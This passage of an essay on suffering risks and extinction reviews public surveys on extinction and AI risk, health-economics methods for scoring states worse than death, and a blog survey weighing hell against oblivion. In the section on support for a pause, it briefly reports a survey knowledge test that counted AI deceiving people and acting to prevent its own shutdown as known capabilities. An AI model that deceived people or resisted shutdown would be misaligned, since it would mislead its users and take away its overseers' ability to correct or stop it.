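Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that astronomical suffering is too likely to ignore because it could come about in many independent ways, but it gives no estimate of the probability. Ten independent routes add up to about a 1% chance if each has a 0.1% chance, but only one in a hundred million if each has a chance of one in a billion, so counting routes doesn't help unless we have some idea how likely each one is. Factory farming and slavery at least show that people will tolerate enormous suffering when it is useful to them.

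Some readers have considered s-risks and decided that they matter little. When someone asked on LessWrong in 2022 how likely fates worse than extinction are, one person answered that hell was so improbable that it added little to the total beside "the big 0 of extinction" and the large value of a flourishing galaxy. This person seems to have accepted the risk deliberately, though they gave no figures. Extinction adds zero to the total however likely it is, so they only needed to compare hell with the flourishing galaxy, which they also considered unlikely.

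### Too hard to influence

A person can also take s-risks very seriously and work on something else. It is hard to predict how an action today will affect events centuries from now. DiGiovanni suggests looking for moments when the world may settle into a lasting state, such as the creation of the first AI able to protect its own goals from change. We would then have to predict only which state we are heading for. But even the effect of alignment research is unclear, since it could prevent wars between AIs and also make near misses more likely. Several respondents thought that solving alignment was the way to prevent s-risks, which would make a separate programme unnecessary.

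Others have no practical way to work on s-risks. One respondent imagined a nurse who reads a book about AI, finds it convincing, and would need a second degree before applying to organisations that reject most applicants. Another respondent expects human sadists to torture digital minds for fun if nothing changes, and ranks s-risks second among all the world's problems. It would be wrong to conclude from these people's jobs that they had neglected s-risks.

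## How the public rates human extinction

Unlike people who have argued about s-risks for years, most of the public has probably never thought for long about how bad extinction would be. The public's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

The best-known question comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this on about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*.

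### The last fifth of humanity

Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- A: There is no catastrophe.
- B: A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

The researchers lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Everyone who ranked A best and C worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. The researchers describe people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad."

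In the British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw this version gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213, or 23%, found extinction uniquely bad.

If A is set at zero on a utility scale, the majority's answer means that extinction is less than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity. Someone who counts only deaths would agree, since 8 billion deaths are 1.25 times as many as 6.4 billion. Counting Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future people would put the ratio above a million. The question shows only whether a person's ratio is above or below two, so it can't distinguish a ratio of 1.25 from one of 1.9.

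Other participants saw altered versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
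| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and his colleagues used zebras because their extinction would hardly affect humans. They expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for human victims, and so to pay more attention to the loss of the species. The result fits that expectation, but it may also reflect habit, because conservation campaigns have taught us to think about wildlife in terms of species. The sterilisation version, which removes the deaths more directly, doubled the share in Britain, but the rise in the United States was small enough that it could be due to chance.

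The reminder was that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and would have none if everyone died. It more than doubled the share in both countries, and the researchers conclude that people neglect the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. This seems right for some participants, but the text also included an instruction, partly in bold, to remember to consider those consequences, so a few may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

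Half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still found the first difference greater after the reminder. They may hold a person-affecting view, or they may not expect the future to be very good. In Schubert and colleagues' first study, 183 Americans expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future considered extinction worse.

In the utopia version, any surviving humanity would reach a world without war, crime or depression, even after a catastrophe that killed 80% of people. Given this version, most people found extinction uniquely bad. This doesn't show that believing in utopia makes people more cautious about AI. If utopia is coming anyway, a launch that kills everyone would destroy more, so people should accept less risk. If only AI can bring utopia, they have more to gain from the launch and should accept more risk. The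 experiment captures only the first effect.

The specialists in the last column did not need a reminder to find extinction uniquely bad, but there were only 71 of them, recruited through effective altruist newsletters and social media groups. Among the public, people who scored higher on a test of whether they resist their first answer were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that at least some of the majority would change their minds after more thought.

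### How likely extinction must be to come first

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with four studies in the United States and one in China. Between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The median American put its probability at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%. An earlier American survey of 395 people, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, also found a median of 5% for the next hundred years.

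The researchers then asked how likely extinction would have to be before reducing the risk became the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

The question includes no benefit in exchange for the risk, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how much risk people find acceptable. For example, a voter could want the government to put healthcare first because it knows how to build hospitals, and still refuse a 1% chance of extinction whatever the reward.

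People's priorities also depend on whether they have to choose between issues. When the question stood alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order but ahead of transport. Opinions differed more about extinction than about any other issue, and some people ranked it near the top. The median American wanted to spend 11% of global income on reducing extinction risks and thought that we currently spend 2%. The 11% is higher than the best level of spending on AI risk alone in Jones's simulations, which is 8.1% of GDP on average.

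Two experiments tested whether people set priorities by weighing probability against severity. In the first, some participants began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This made the much greater scale of extinction obvious, and the median probability they required for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing problems such as homelessness, they favoured preventing extinction no more than other participants did.

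In the second experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, using examples such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Most participants solved the practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method for the remaining questions. Their priorities and the probability they required didn't change, but their estimates of extinction risk were lower, with a median of 5% compared with 12% among people without the training.

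Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed, but they can't rule out that participants already reasoned in roughly this way or didn't see how to apply the lesson. The city experiment is the stronger evidence of neglect, because it changed a number that should have affected people's priorities and those priorities stayed the same.

People seem to rank extinction low despite thinking it would be severe. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and about 120 AI experts to rate 18 AI risks separately for likelihood and impact. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more severe. The voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than the experts did.

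### Why AI is so rarely a top issue

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, only about 2% gave both answers. Around two-thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue must therefore have had some other reason.

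"Don't care" is a harsh summary, because these voters could list only two things and all of them could have ranked AI third. But it is still odd to expect the end of humanity and worry more about something else.

Some respondents may not have meant much by "likely". Android Central said in a 2025 headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the YouGov poll behind the story, 61% also said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If a majority held each view, at least a tenth of respondents must have held both. The two views are compatible, since an AI less intelligent than humans might still help somebody make a biological weapon, but many people probably say "likely" about anything they can easily imagine. Coleman and his colleagues mention an older survey in which only 3% gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction.

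These opinions can also change within an evening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who came to hear Soares talk about his book at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The audience was self-selected and had just listened to a persuasive speaker, but voters who answer a pollster's question about extinction may have thought about it even less than this audience had.

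Others may feel powerless. When Coleman and his colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce extinction risks, participants gave governments 5.8 out of 7 and ordinary citizens only 3.0. Feeling powerless would explain why people don't campaign about AI, but it explains the poll less well. Voters put the healthcare system first, even though an ordinary citizen can't do much about that either. Voters also choose the governments that they think could reduce extinction risks.

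A better explanation is that other problems feel closer. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI on six themes. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In Australia, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the top concerns. Axios observes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

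Trippenbach and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. One is that people tend to avoid reminders of their own death, much as a respondent in Drescher's discussion stays away from s-risks out of fear. The other is that people struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because death alone doesn't seem to put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and people in the focus groups readily brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

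Jain also thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. He compares it to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls already showed that overturning it was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Mass unemployment caused by AI could change opinion in the same way. But if people only weigh a danger once they have felt it, they will never weigh extinction, because no voters would be left to change their minds.

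Some people may have considered extinction and have less to lose from it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, against 29% of those aged 65 or over. The age groups differed more in their concern than in how likely they thought extinction was. We would expect this under Bostrom's model, because older people have fewer years at stake.

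### People who mention AI without a prompt

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys that asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. This wording avoids suggesting AI to people, as asking whether AI will cause extinction would. "Robots" and "computers" counted as AI, but "technology" didn't.

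| Date | Share who listed AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The latest figure comes from about 300 participants, so its margin of error is roughly five points. People who take online surveys for money may also know more about AI than other people. The group doesn't think the 34% means much on its own. The rise is harder to dismiss, because the method stayed the same.

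Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in the summer of 2024. It estimated that 9% of the British public would list AI, about as many as would list natural disasters, while 58% would list climate change and 42% nuclear weapons. Answers to prompted questions have changed less. According to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), the share of Australians who see a risk of extinction from AI within twenty years rose from 20% in 2023 to 25% in 2025.

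At the end of 2022, more than nine in ten Americans could list three ways humanity could die out without thinking of AI. Many of them can't have accepted the risk deliberately, because they hadn't thought of it. That explanation is weakening as more people bring up AI on their own.

### Support for a pause

Polls on AI policy suggest that the public is not indifferent to human extinction. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 30% said that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI".

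Support for a pause may be weaker than it looks. Regulating AI "like software", which is presumably much looser than a pause, was at least as popular in the same survey, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both. People also give up nothing by supporting a pause in a poll, much as they gave up nothing by calling extinction the very highest priority when no other issue was on the list.

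Bryson Gillette also asked which risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was, the same as for AI becoming impossible to control and one point more than for the concentration of power. So people didn't single out extinction as a reason against building AI. The figure for extinction was 79% among people who knew most about what AI can already do and 48% among those who knew least. Ignorance may lead people to neglect the risk, but the knowledge test may also partly have measured suspicion of AI, because it gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown.

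Decker claims that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. In the survey, however, only 58% called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about a fifth called it a bad one. Some of them may want the cures but would prefer human doctors to find them. Still, this trade is clearly less attractive to the public than Decker assumes.

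### How much risk would people accept?

The survey closest to this question was done in Australia. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% "catastrophic risk" in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

By the formula for thresholds, people who refuse a 1% risk consider the catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as those benefits are good. Bostrom's life-expectancy formula would allow a 33% risk of death for 20 extra years, even without the help with climate change. Half of the respondents therefore refuse a risk at most 1/33 as large as the one his simplest model allows. They may be counting future generations or object to gambling with other people's lives. Some may not believe the offer, as only 23% trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.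 "Catastrophic" also need not mean extinction, and anyone who refused while imagining a smaller disaster is more cautious than the figure of 99 implies.

The same survey found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. If the half who didn't rule out a 1% risk would take it, at least 44% of respondents want airline-level safety but would also accept a risk 300,000 times as high. This difference could be sensible, because only the question about the 1% risk offers a reward, and the reward is enormous. But it means we can't infer the risk a person would accept from a question about safety standards.

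Noetel also reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Suppose again that the catastrophe is extinction and that AI would otherwise save all of the 60 million people who die each year. The delay would then lead to 600 million deaths, while reducing the risk by 4.5 percentage points would save an expected 360 million lives. On this count, the delay is worthwhile only if AI would save fewer than 60% of the people who die during it. Most respondents probably didn't make this calculation, and many would doubt that AI could save so many people. But they are far from seeing delay mainly as a cause of death, as Barnett would need the public to, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

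These answers also show that people can refuse to accept large risks from AI without agreeing with Parfit. Most members of the public in the extinction experiments considered losing everyone less than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity, but the deaths of billions are enough to justify caution.

No survey appears to have asked a representative sample for the highest risk of extinction they would accept. The Australian question comes closest, but it fixes the risk at 1%, so we can't tell whether the people who didn't refuse would stop at 2% or 50%. None of these surveys includes an outcome worse than extinction.

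The 2019 experiments may contain an accidental hint about such outcomes. Among the Oxford students who saw the original version, 65 of 99 ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. When the question said that survivors would have a wonderful future, 82 of 97 did. Perhaps some students thought that living on after the death of 80% of humanity would be worse than extinction unless the future was sure to be good. They might equally have thought that the planet would be better off with fewer people, or with none.

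## How health economists measure states worse than death

The surveys about AI include no outcome worse than extinction, but health economists have been scoring states worse than death for decades. They do this because health services that compare treatments need scores even for illnesses so bad that patients would rather die. In their interviews, many people rate at least some conditions below death, but the design of the interview often determines how low the answers can go.

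Health economists score health states on a scale where, by convention, full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Multiplying a state's score by the years someone spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at 0.7 is seven QALYs. Most recent studies describe the states with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that covers five dimensions of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, which makes 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 possible states. Researchers write a state as five digits, one for each dimension. The worst state, 55555, describes someone who can't walk, wash or carry on with daily life, and who has extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression.

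### Trading years of life

In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks a person to choose between ten years in some health state and x years in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer changes x until the person can't decide. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten years in a wheelchair, life in a wheelchair scores 7/10, or 0.7. A person who would give up all ten years has no more years to give up, so this question can't produce a score below zero.

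Older studies switched to a different question for states worse than dead. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes the procedure. The choice is now between dying immediately and living for 10 − x years in the state, followed by x years in full health. Immediate death is worth zero, so at the point of indifference the value v of the state satisfies

(10 − x) × v + x × 1 = 0,

which gives v = −x / (10 − x).

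| Years in the state | Healthy years needed afterwards (x) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 |
| 1 | 9 | −9 |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | −39 |

The interviewers moved in steps of three months, so the lowest value they could record was −39. Monthly steps would have allowed −119, and daily steps about −3,650. *Time trade-off* explains that the smallest unit of time people can trade sets the lowest value. Someone who thinks the state is infinitely bad would refuse even a day of it, so no step size could record their view.

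### Why researchers shrink the negative numbers

If 99 people score a state at 0.5 and one scores it at −39, the average is about 0.1. To limit the effect of such extreme scores, the Canadian study replaced every negative score v with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975 and −1 into −0.5. A British leukaemia study, *Population preference values for health states*, replaced every score below −1 with −1.

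There is a good argument for limits like these. A health service spends everyone's money, and one person who has extreme views or misunderstood the question shouldn't decide which treatments thousands of others receive. But nobody has a strong reason to set the limit at −1 in particular. *The QALY is ableist* calls the choice rather arbitrary, and *Drop Dead* (2020) notes that economists have never agreed on a lower bound.

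Rescaling also contradicts people's answers. Suppose someone needs five healthy years to make up for five years in the state. Their answer gives the state a value of −1, which the formula changes to −0.5. In the QALY calculation, two and a half healthy years then make up for five bad ones, a trade this person would have refused.

### The composite method and its floor

Most recent national studies use the composite time trade-off, which Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, tested on 121 people in Rotterdam. It begins with the ordinary question. If a person gives up all ten years, the interviewer puts ten healthy years in front of the bad ones. The choice is now between y healthy years and a 20-year life, with ten years in full health followed by ten in the state. At the point of indifference, y = 10 + 10v, so

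v = (y − 10) / 10.

Nobody can have fewer than zero healthy years, so v can't fall below −1.

A woman might accept three months in state 55555 only in return for 9.75 healthy years. A man might think a year in that state is exactly as bad as a healthy year is good.

| | The woman | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the older procedure | −39 | −1 |
| The same value after rescaling | −0.975 | −0.5 |
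| Worth of the 20-year life, in healthy years | 10 − 390 = −380 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Healthy years that seem equally good (y) | None; she prefers immediate death | 0 |
| Value under the composite method | −1 | −1 |

The composite method gives them the same score, although she considers the state 39 times as bad as he does. To find her point of indifference, the interviewer would have to offer 390 healthy years before the ten bad ones.

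This difference greatly changes the result in the extended version of Bostrom's model. With a 10% risk of extinction, a person who scores each of 1,400 years of misery at −1 should accept up to a 44% chance of that misery. If the person scores each year at −39, the limit is about 2%. An economist who took the woman's −1 literally would conclude that she should accept gambles she would find appalling.

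The lowest value a person can give depends on the ratio of healthy years to bad ones. Janssen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in four countries that placed ten healthy years before five bad ones, which lowers the limit to −2. In that study, nine people (11%) gave one severe state a value below −1.

Liao, Rand and colleagues (2022), in *Censoring in the time trade-off valuation*, offered people in Taiwan extra healthy years whenever they indicated a value below −1. Of the 1,000 respondents, 429 did so at least once. In about 80% of these tasks, the person never reached a point of indifference. *Beyond 10-year lead-times in EQ-5D-5L* (2023) analyzes the same survey, including offers of up to 50 healthy years. Turning down 50 years implies a value below −5. With these answers included, the estimate for the worst state was −2.39, compared with −0.78 and −0.96 in two conventional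 models.

*Modifying the Composite Time Trade-Off Method to Improve Its Discriminatory Power* (2023) reports a similar result from an experiment with two altered versions of the task. The average value for 55555 was −0.53 under the standard method and −2.15 and −2.52 under the altered ones.

The estimate of −2.39 is not a reliable measure of the value that the floor had hidden. According to Janssen and colleagues, people trade away more years when they have more to trade, so a longer scale tends to produce lower values. The Taiwanese estimates also became much less certain, and Liao and colleagues concluded that offering more time was not a promising solution. Someone who turns down 50 healthy years may think the state is infinitely bad, but a 60-year-old may also find it hard to take seriously an offer to live to 120.

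Statisticians can keep the floor of −1 and try to correct for it. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* interprets an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower". A Tobit model then estimates the answers below −1 from the ones above it, usually by assuming that they all follow a bell curve. The result depends on a tail that nobody has observed, as in Weitzman's work on catastrophes. In Taiwan, this correction lowered the value of the worst state from −0.78 to −0.96, a much smaller change than asking people about longer periods produced.

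### How many answers fall below zero?

In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago*, Bailey, Jonker and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,079 adults, who each scored ten health states. About 19% of the answers were negative (worse than death), and only 3% were exactly zero. The lowest score allowed was −1, and 6% of the answers were at that limit. Roughly a third of the negative answers might therefore have been lower if the scale had allowed it.

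In the Netherlands, about 21% of answers were negative, going by the counts in Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*. Of 983 people, 601 scored at least one state below death. The other 382 (39%) never did, even though everyone had to score 55555, the worst state of illness. They declined to say that ten years in that state was worse than death, though Drescher called it very rare to think that nothing is worse than death. Some of them would surely answer differently about torture.

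Two of the Dutch respondents gave −1 to all ten states, including one with only a slight problem in a single area. They probably misunderstood the task or wanted to finish it quickly. Economists reasonably worry about letting such answers go down to −39.

A country's value set gives an average score for each of the 3,125 states. The table combines figures from Bailey and colleagues; Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024), *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*; and Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), *Valuing health‐related quality of life*.

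| Value set | Score of the worst state | States with a score below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | −0.31 | 4.7% |
| England (2017) | −0.29 | 5.1% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | −0.56 | 7.6% |
| Norway | −0.45 | 10.7% |
| United States | −0.57 | 20.0% |
| Denmark | −0.76 | 21.9% |
| UK (converted from 1990s answers) | −0.59 | 26.7% |

A state's average score can be above zero even though a large minority would rather die than live in it. The gap between Denmark and Sweden is hard to attribute to culture alone, because the national studies don't all use the same statistical model, and Bailey and colleagues found that the share of answers at −1 differed somewhat between interviewers within the same country.

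In Britain, the score of the worst state has changed considerably from one value set to the next. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) draws on interviews with 1,200 adults. The worst state now scores −0.57, according to the Office of Health Economics report *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. That is almost the same as in the 1990s, but twice as far below death as in the English set of 2017. It seems unlikely that people's dread of severe illness halved and then doubled again. *EQ-5D population norms for England* points to differences in how researchers collected and modelled the answers in the two newer sets. The scores matter in practice because NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, has used the new set since August 2026.

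The wording of the question matters at least as much as the country. In *Making Composite Time Trade-Off Sensitive for Worse-than-Dead Health States* (2025), 480 people valued 12 states each. Under the standard method, they rated 26% of states worse than death. Another group, who didn't have to start by choosing between ten years in the state and immediate death, rated 47% worse than death. Perhaps people hesitate to say outright that they would rather die now, and find it easier to give up healthy years further in the future. *This Dead or That Dead* also found that questions that should in theory give the same answer produced very different judgments about whether a state was worse than death.

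In *Assessing a dire fate* (2025), some of the 198 participants instead chose between living with a condition and taking a risky treatment, a choice closer to the gambles that define utility. With both gambles and time trade-offs, researchers could better distinguish bad states from very bad ones when they used one procedure for the whole scale instead of switching procedures at zero.

A long-standing worry about the composite method is that the average negative answer hardly changes as states get worse. If negative answers are mostly noise, it makes sense to record only that they are below zero. *Censoring Time Trade-off Values at 0 Versus at −1* tested this approach on data from five countries. Roudijk and colleagues explain the flat average differently. Suppose Anna scores a severe state at −0.6 and a very severe one at −0.8, while Ben scores them at 0.1 and −0.2. The average negative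 answer rises from −0.6, when only Anna's score is negative, to −0.5, when both are, even though both people think the second state is worse. When Roudijk and colleagues followed each person separately, the negative scores did fall with severity. So I wouldn't dismiss the negative answers as noise, though the 2025 experiments suggest that the switch at zero still distorts them.

### People who stop at zero for other reasons

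Some people give a terrible illness a score of zero, the same as death, without having judged that nothing is worse than death. Their scores can still be mistaken for that judgment.

Time trade-off makes people choose a shorter life, which many religions forbid. Barry, Hobbins and colleagues (2018), in *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, surveyed 160 people in Ireland, nearly all from a Catholic background. Those who went to services every week were less likely to support euthanasia, and opponents of euthanasia were less likely to score any state below zero. A devout Catholic may dread 55555 as much as anyone else but not score it below zero because she feels she has no right to choose death.

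In Poland, people who believed in an afterlife gave up fewer years of life for better health. Jakubczyk, Golicki and Niewada (2016), in *(Belief in) life after death impacts the utility of life before it*, asked whether this difference is a real preference or an artefact of the method. It could be either. Some believers think that life is precious in any condition, so they sincerely consider no state worse than death. Others are following a rule about what they may do, so their answers are weak evidence of how bad they think the illness is. Belief in an afterlife also changes what "dead" means, since a person who expects heaven or hell isn't comparing the illness with nonexistence.

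Not every study finds a link with religion. Barry and colleagues mention a Dutch study that found no effect of belief in an afterlife. *Do time trade-off values fully capture attitudes* describes the evidence on religion as ambiguous but the effect of views on euthanasia as clear.

Someone who refuses to score an illness below zero because their religion forbids ending life could still reject even a tiny chance of hell from AI. Turning down that gamble doesn't require anyone to choose an earlier death.

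Others stop at zero because they are confused or in a hurry. Janssen and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people answered online or in groups, and large numbers scored even mild states at zero, as though a slight health problem were as bad as death. The online respondents typically spent 17 seconds on a task. People in Rotterdam who had an interviewer beside them took about 68 seconds, and fewer of them scored the mildest states at zero. In Trinidad and Tobago, quality checks flagged 63 interviews because the interviewer had not properly explained the part about states worse than dead. We can't infer much from a score of zero if the person didn't know they could go lower.

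Even people who value some health states below zero find this difficult. Liao, Yang and colleagues spoke to 19 such people in Singapore for *How Do Individuals Value Worse-Than-Dead EQ-5D-5L Health States*. Most weighed years against health carefully, but some took shortcuts such as ignoring part of the description. Participants struggled to switch to the second type of question and to imagine the states.

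Finally, *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* (Stalmeier and Roudijk, 2024) reports that some people want to stay alive "at all costs" and won't give up any years. In most of the studies it reviewed, people with advantages such as a job, a spouse or children gave up fewer years. A father might accept ten years of pain to see his children grow up. His answer reflects both how bad the illness is and how much he values being there for them. He wouldn't have that reason to survive in a future where his children were suffering too.

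Stalmeier and Roudijk suggest a deeper cause, that people cling to longer life to keep thoughts of death away. But in *Unconscious death thoughts*, Stalmeier, Rencz and colleagues (2026) found no link between such thoughts and the scores people gave to life in a wheelchair, which weakens this idea. An interviewee quoted in the 2024 review didn't want to say that they would rather die immediately, but admitted that they might be unable to imagine the state. Their reluctance looks more like neglect of how bad the state could be than a belief that life is always worth having.

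People can also rate a health state too low. *People in states worse than dead* used the old UK scores to identify Swedes aged 65 and over whose health was rated worse than death. Many of them reported fair or even good well-being. The healthy people who set the scores may have overlooked how well patients adapt, or how much patients enjoy things the questionnaire doesn't cover.

### From ten years of illness to endless torture

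All these interviews concern one person's illness, which lasts ten years and ends in death. Respondents can imagine painkillers, visits from family and good days. A future where an AI or a dictator keeps people alive to hurt them might have none of these, so the score for 55555 may be a very poor guide to how bad such a future would be.

The arithmetic is also uncertain beyond ten years. QALYs count the hundredth year in a state the same as the first. But people might get used to a condition, as some of the older Swedes perhaps had, or find it less bearable over time. Multiplying a score of −1 by a million years assumes that neither happens, which we can't confirm from interviews about ten-year periods.

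People may also misjudge suffering they have never experienced. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* gives the example of someone who, sitting at her computer, would accept a day of torture in exchange for ten more happy years, but would not accept it during the torture. The same problem affects the answers about illness, though many respondents have at least been ill.

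Interviewees answer only about their own health. OHE warns that they may answer differently when they consider what society should do. Someone who would endure 55555 for a few more years of life might refuse to impose it on a stranger, and a decision to launch a dangerous AI would affect billions of strangers.

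## Surveys that trade suffering against death and happiness

Health economists ask about illnesses that last ten years. A few surveys ask people to weigh a lifetime of misery, or even hell, against death. Others ask how much happiness would make up for extreme suffering. The answers differ enormously, so two people who agree about every probability might still disagree about AI because they disagree about how bad extreme suffering is.

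### Drudgery, unhappiness and hell

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked people on social media to choose between suffering and oblivion. The answers of the 1,090 people who took part appear in Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results*. Alexander told them to ignore the effects on anyone else and to answer selfishly. His questions included these:

- Would you rather work 16 hours a day, seven days a week, as a McDonald's cashier until you can no longer do the job, or die painlessly now?
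- Would you rather live to 120 but be unhappy most of the time, or have ten happy and successful years before a car kills you?
- How sure of going to heaven would you need to be before you preferred a world with both heaven and hell to one where death is the end?

As Alexander expected, people who preferred death in one question tended to prefer it in the others, but the correlations were weak, and only a little higher among people who felt most strongly about their answers. Those who tended to prefer death were also slightly more likely to support a right to suicide, and slightly less likely to call themselves happy or to want their bodies frozen for later revival.

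The correlations are weak partly because people imagined different things. One commenter said they would take the long life if they were unhappy 60% of the time, but not 95%. Another chose death over the McDonald's job but preferred the long unhappy life to the short happy one. A third would take the job because they could talk to the customers.

The answers about heaven ranged over the whole scale, from 320 people (29% of everyone who took the survey) who demanded certainty of heaven to 69 (6%) who would accept certain damnation.

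The threshold formula for extinction also converts these answers into a utility scale. With oblivion at zero, a person who needs a probability p of heaven considers hell p/(1 − p) times as bad as heaven is good. This ratio is 1 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, and it has no upper limit at 100%. A person who answers 0% considers hell no worse than oblivion.

As with extinction, the ratio alone doesn't show which of the two outcomes a person feels strongly about. One commenter answered about 0.001%, which makes heaven roughly 100,000 times as good as hell is bad. They may dread hell as much as anyone, but they thought torment could be only finitely bad, while an infinite God could keep making heaven better.

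### Why someone might demand certainty

The 320 people who answered 100% do not necessarily consider hell infinitely bad. Someone who thinks hell is a million times as bad as heaven is good should answer 99.9999%, and many such people would surely just write 100.

Others may be cautious about any gamble with their eternal fate, whatever the odds. If so, they aren't following expected utility, and the formula doesn't apply to them. We could check this by replacing hell with something mild, such as a year of boredom, and seeing whether they still demand certainty of heaven.

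People also had different hells in mind. One reader wrote that their answer was "either 0 or 100, depending on the hell in question". They would take a hell that ended in atonement over oblivion, but would not risk an eternity in the worst conditions possible. A religious Jewish reader answered 100% because they wanted to be certain that any afterlife was just, so we can infer little from their answer about how bad they think torment is.

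Some of the lowest answers are probably mistakes. A few commenters had not realised that a 20% chance of heaven meant an 80% chance of hell. Alexander noticed that the expected correlations became a little stronger when he removed answers below 50%, as they would if some people had given their numbers the wrong way round. But at least two commenters who answered 0% meant it. One fears the end of consciousness more than pain, and could perhaps tolerate pushing a stone up a hill for ever.

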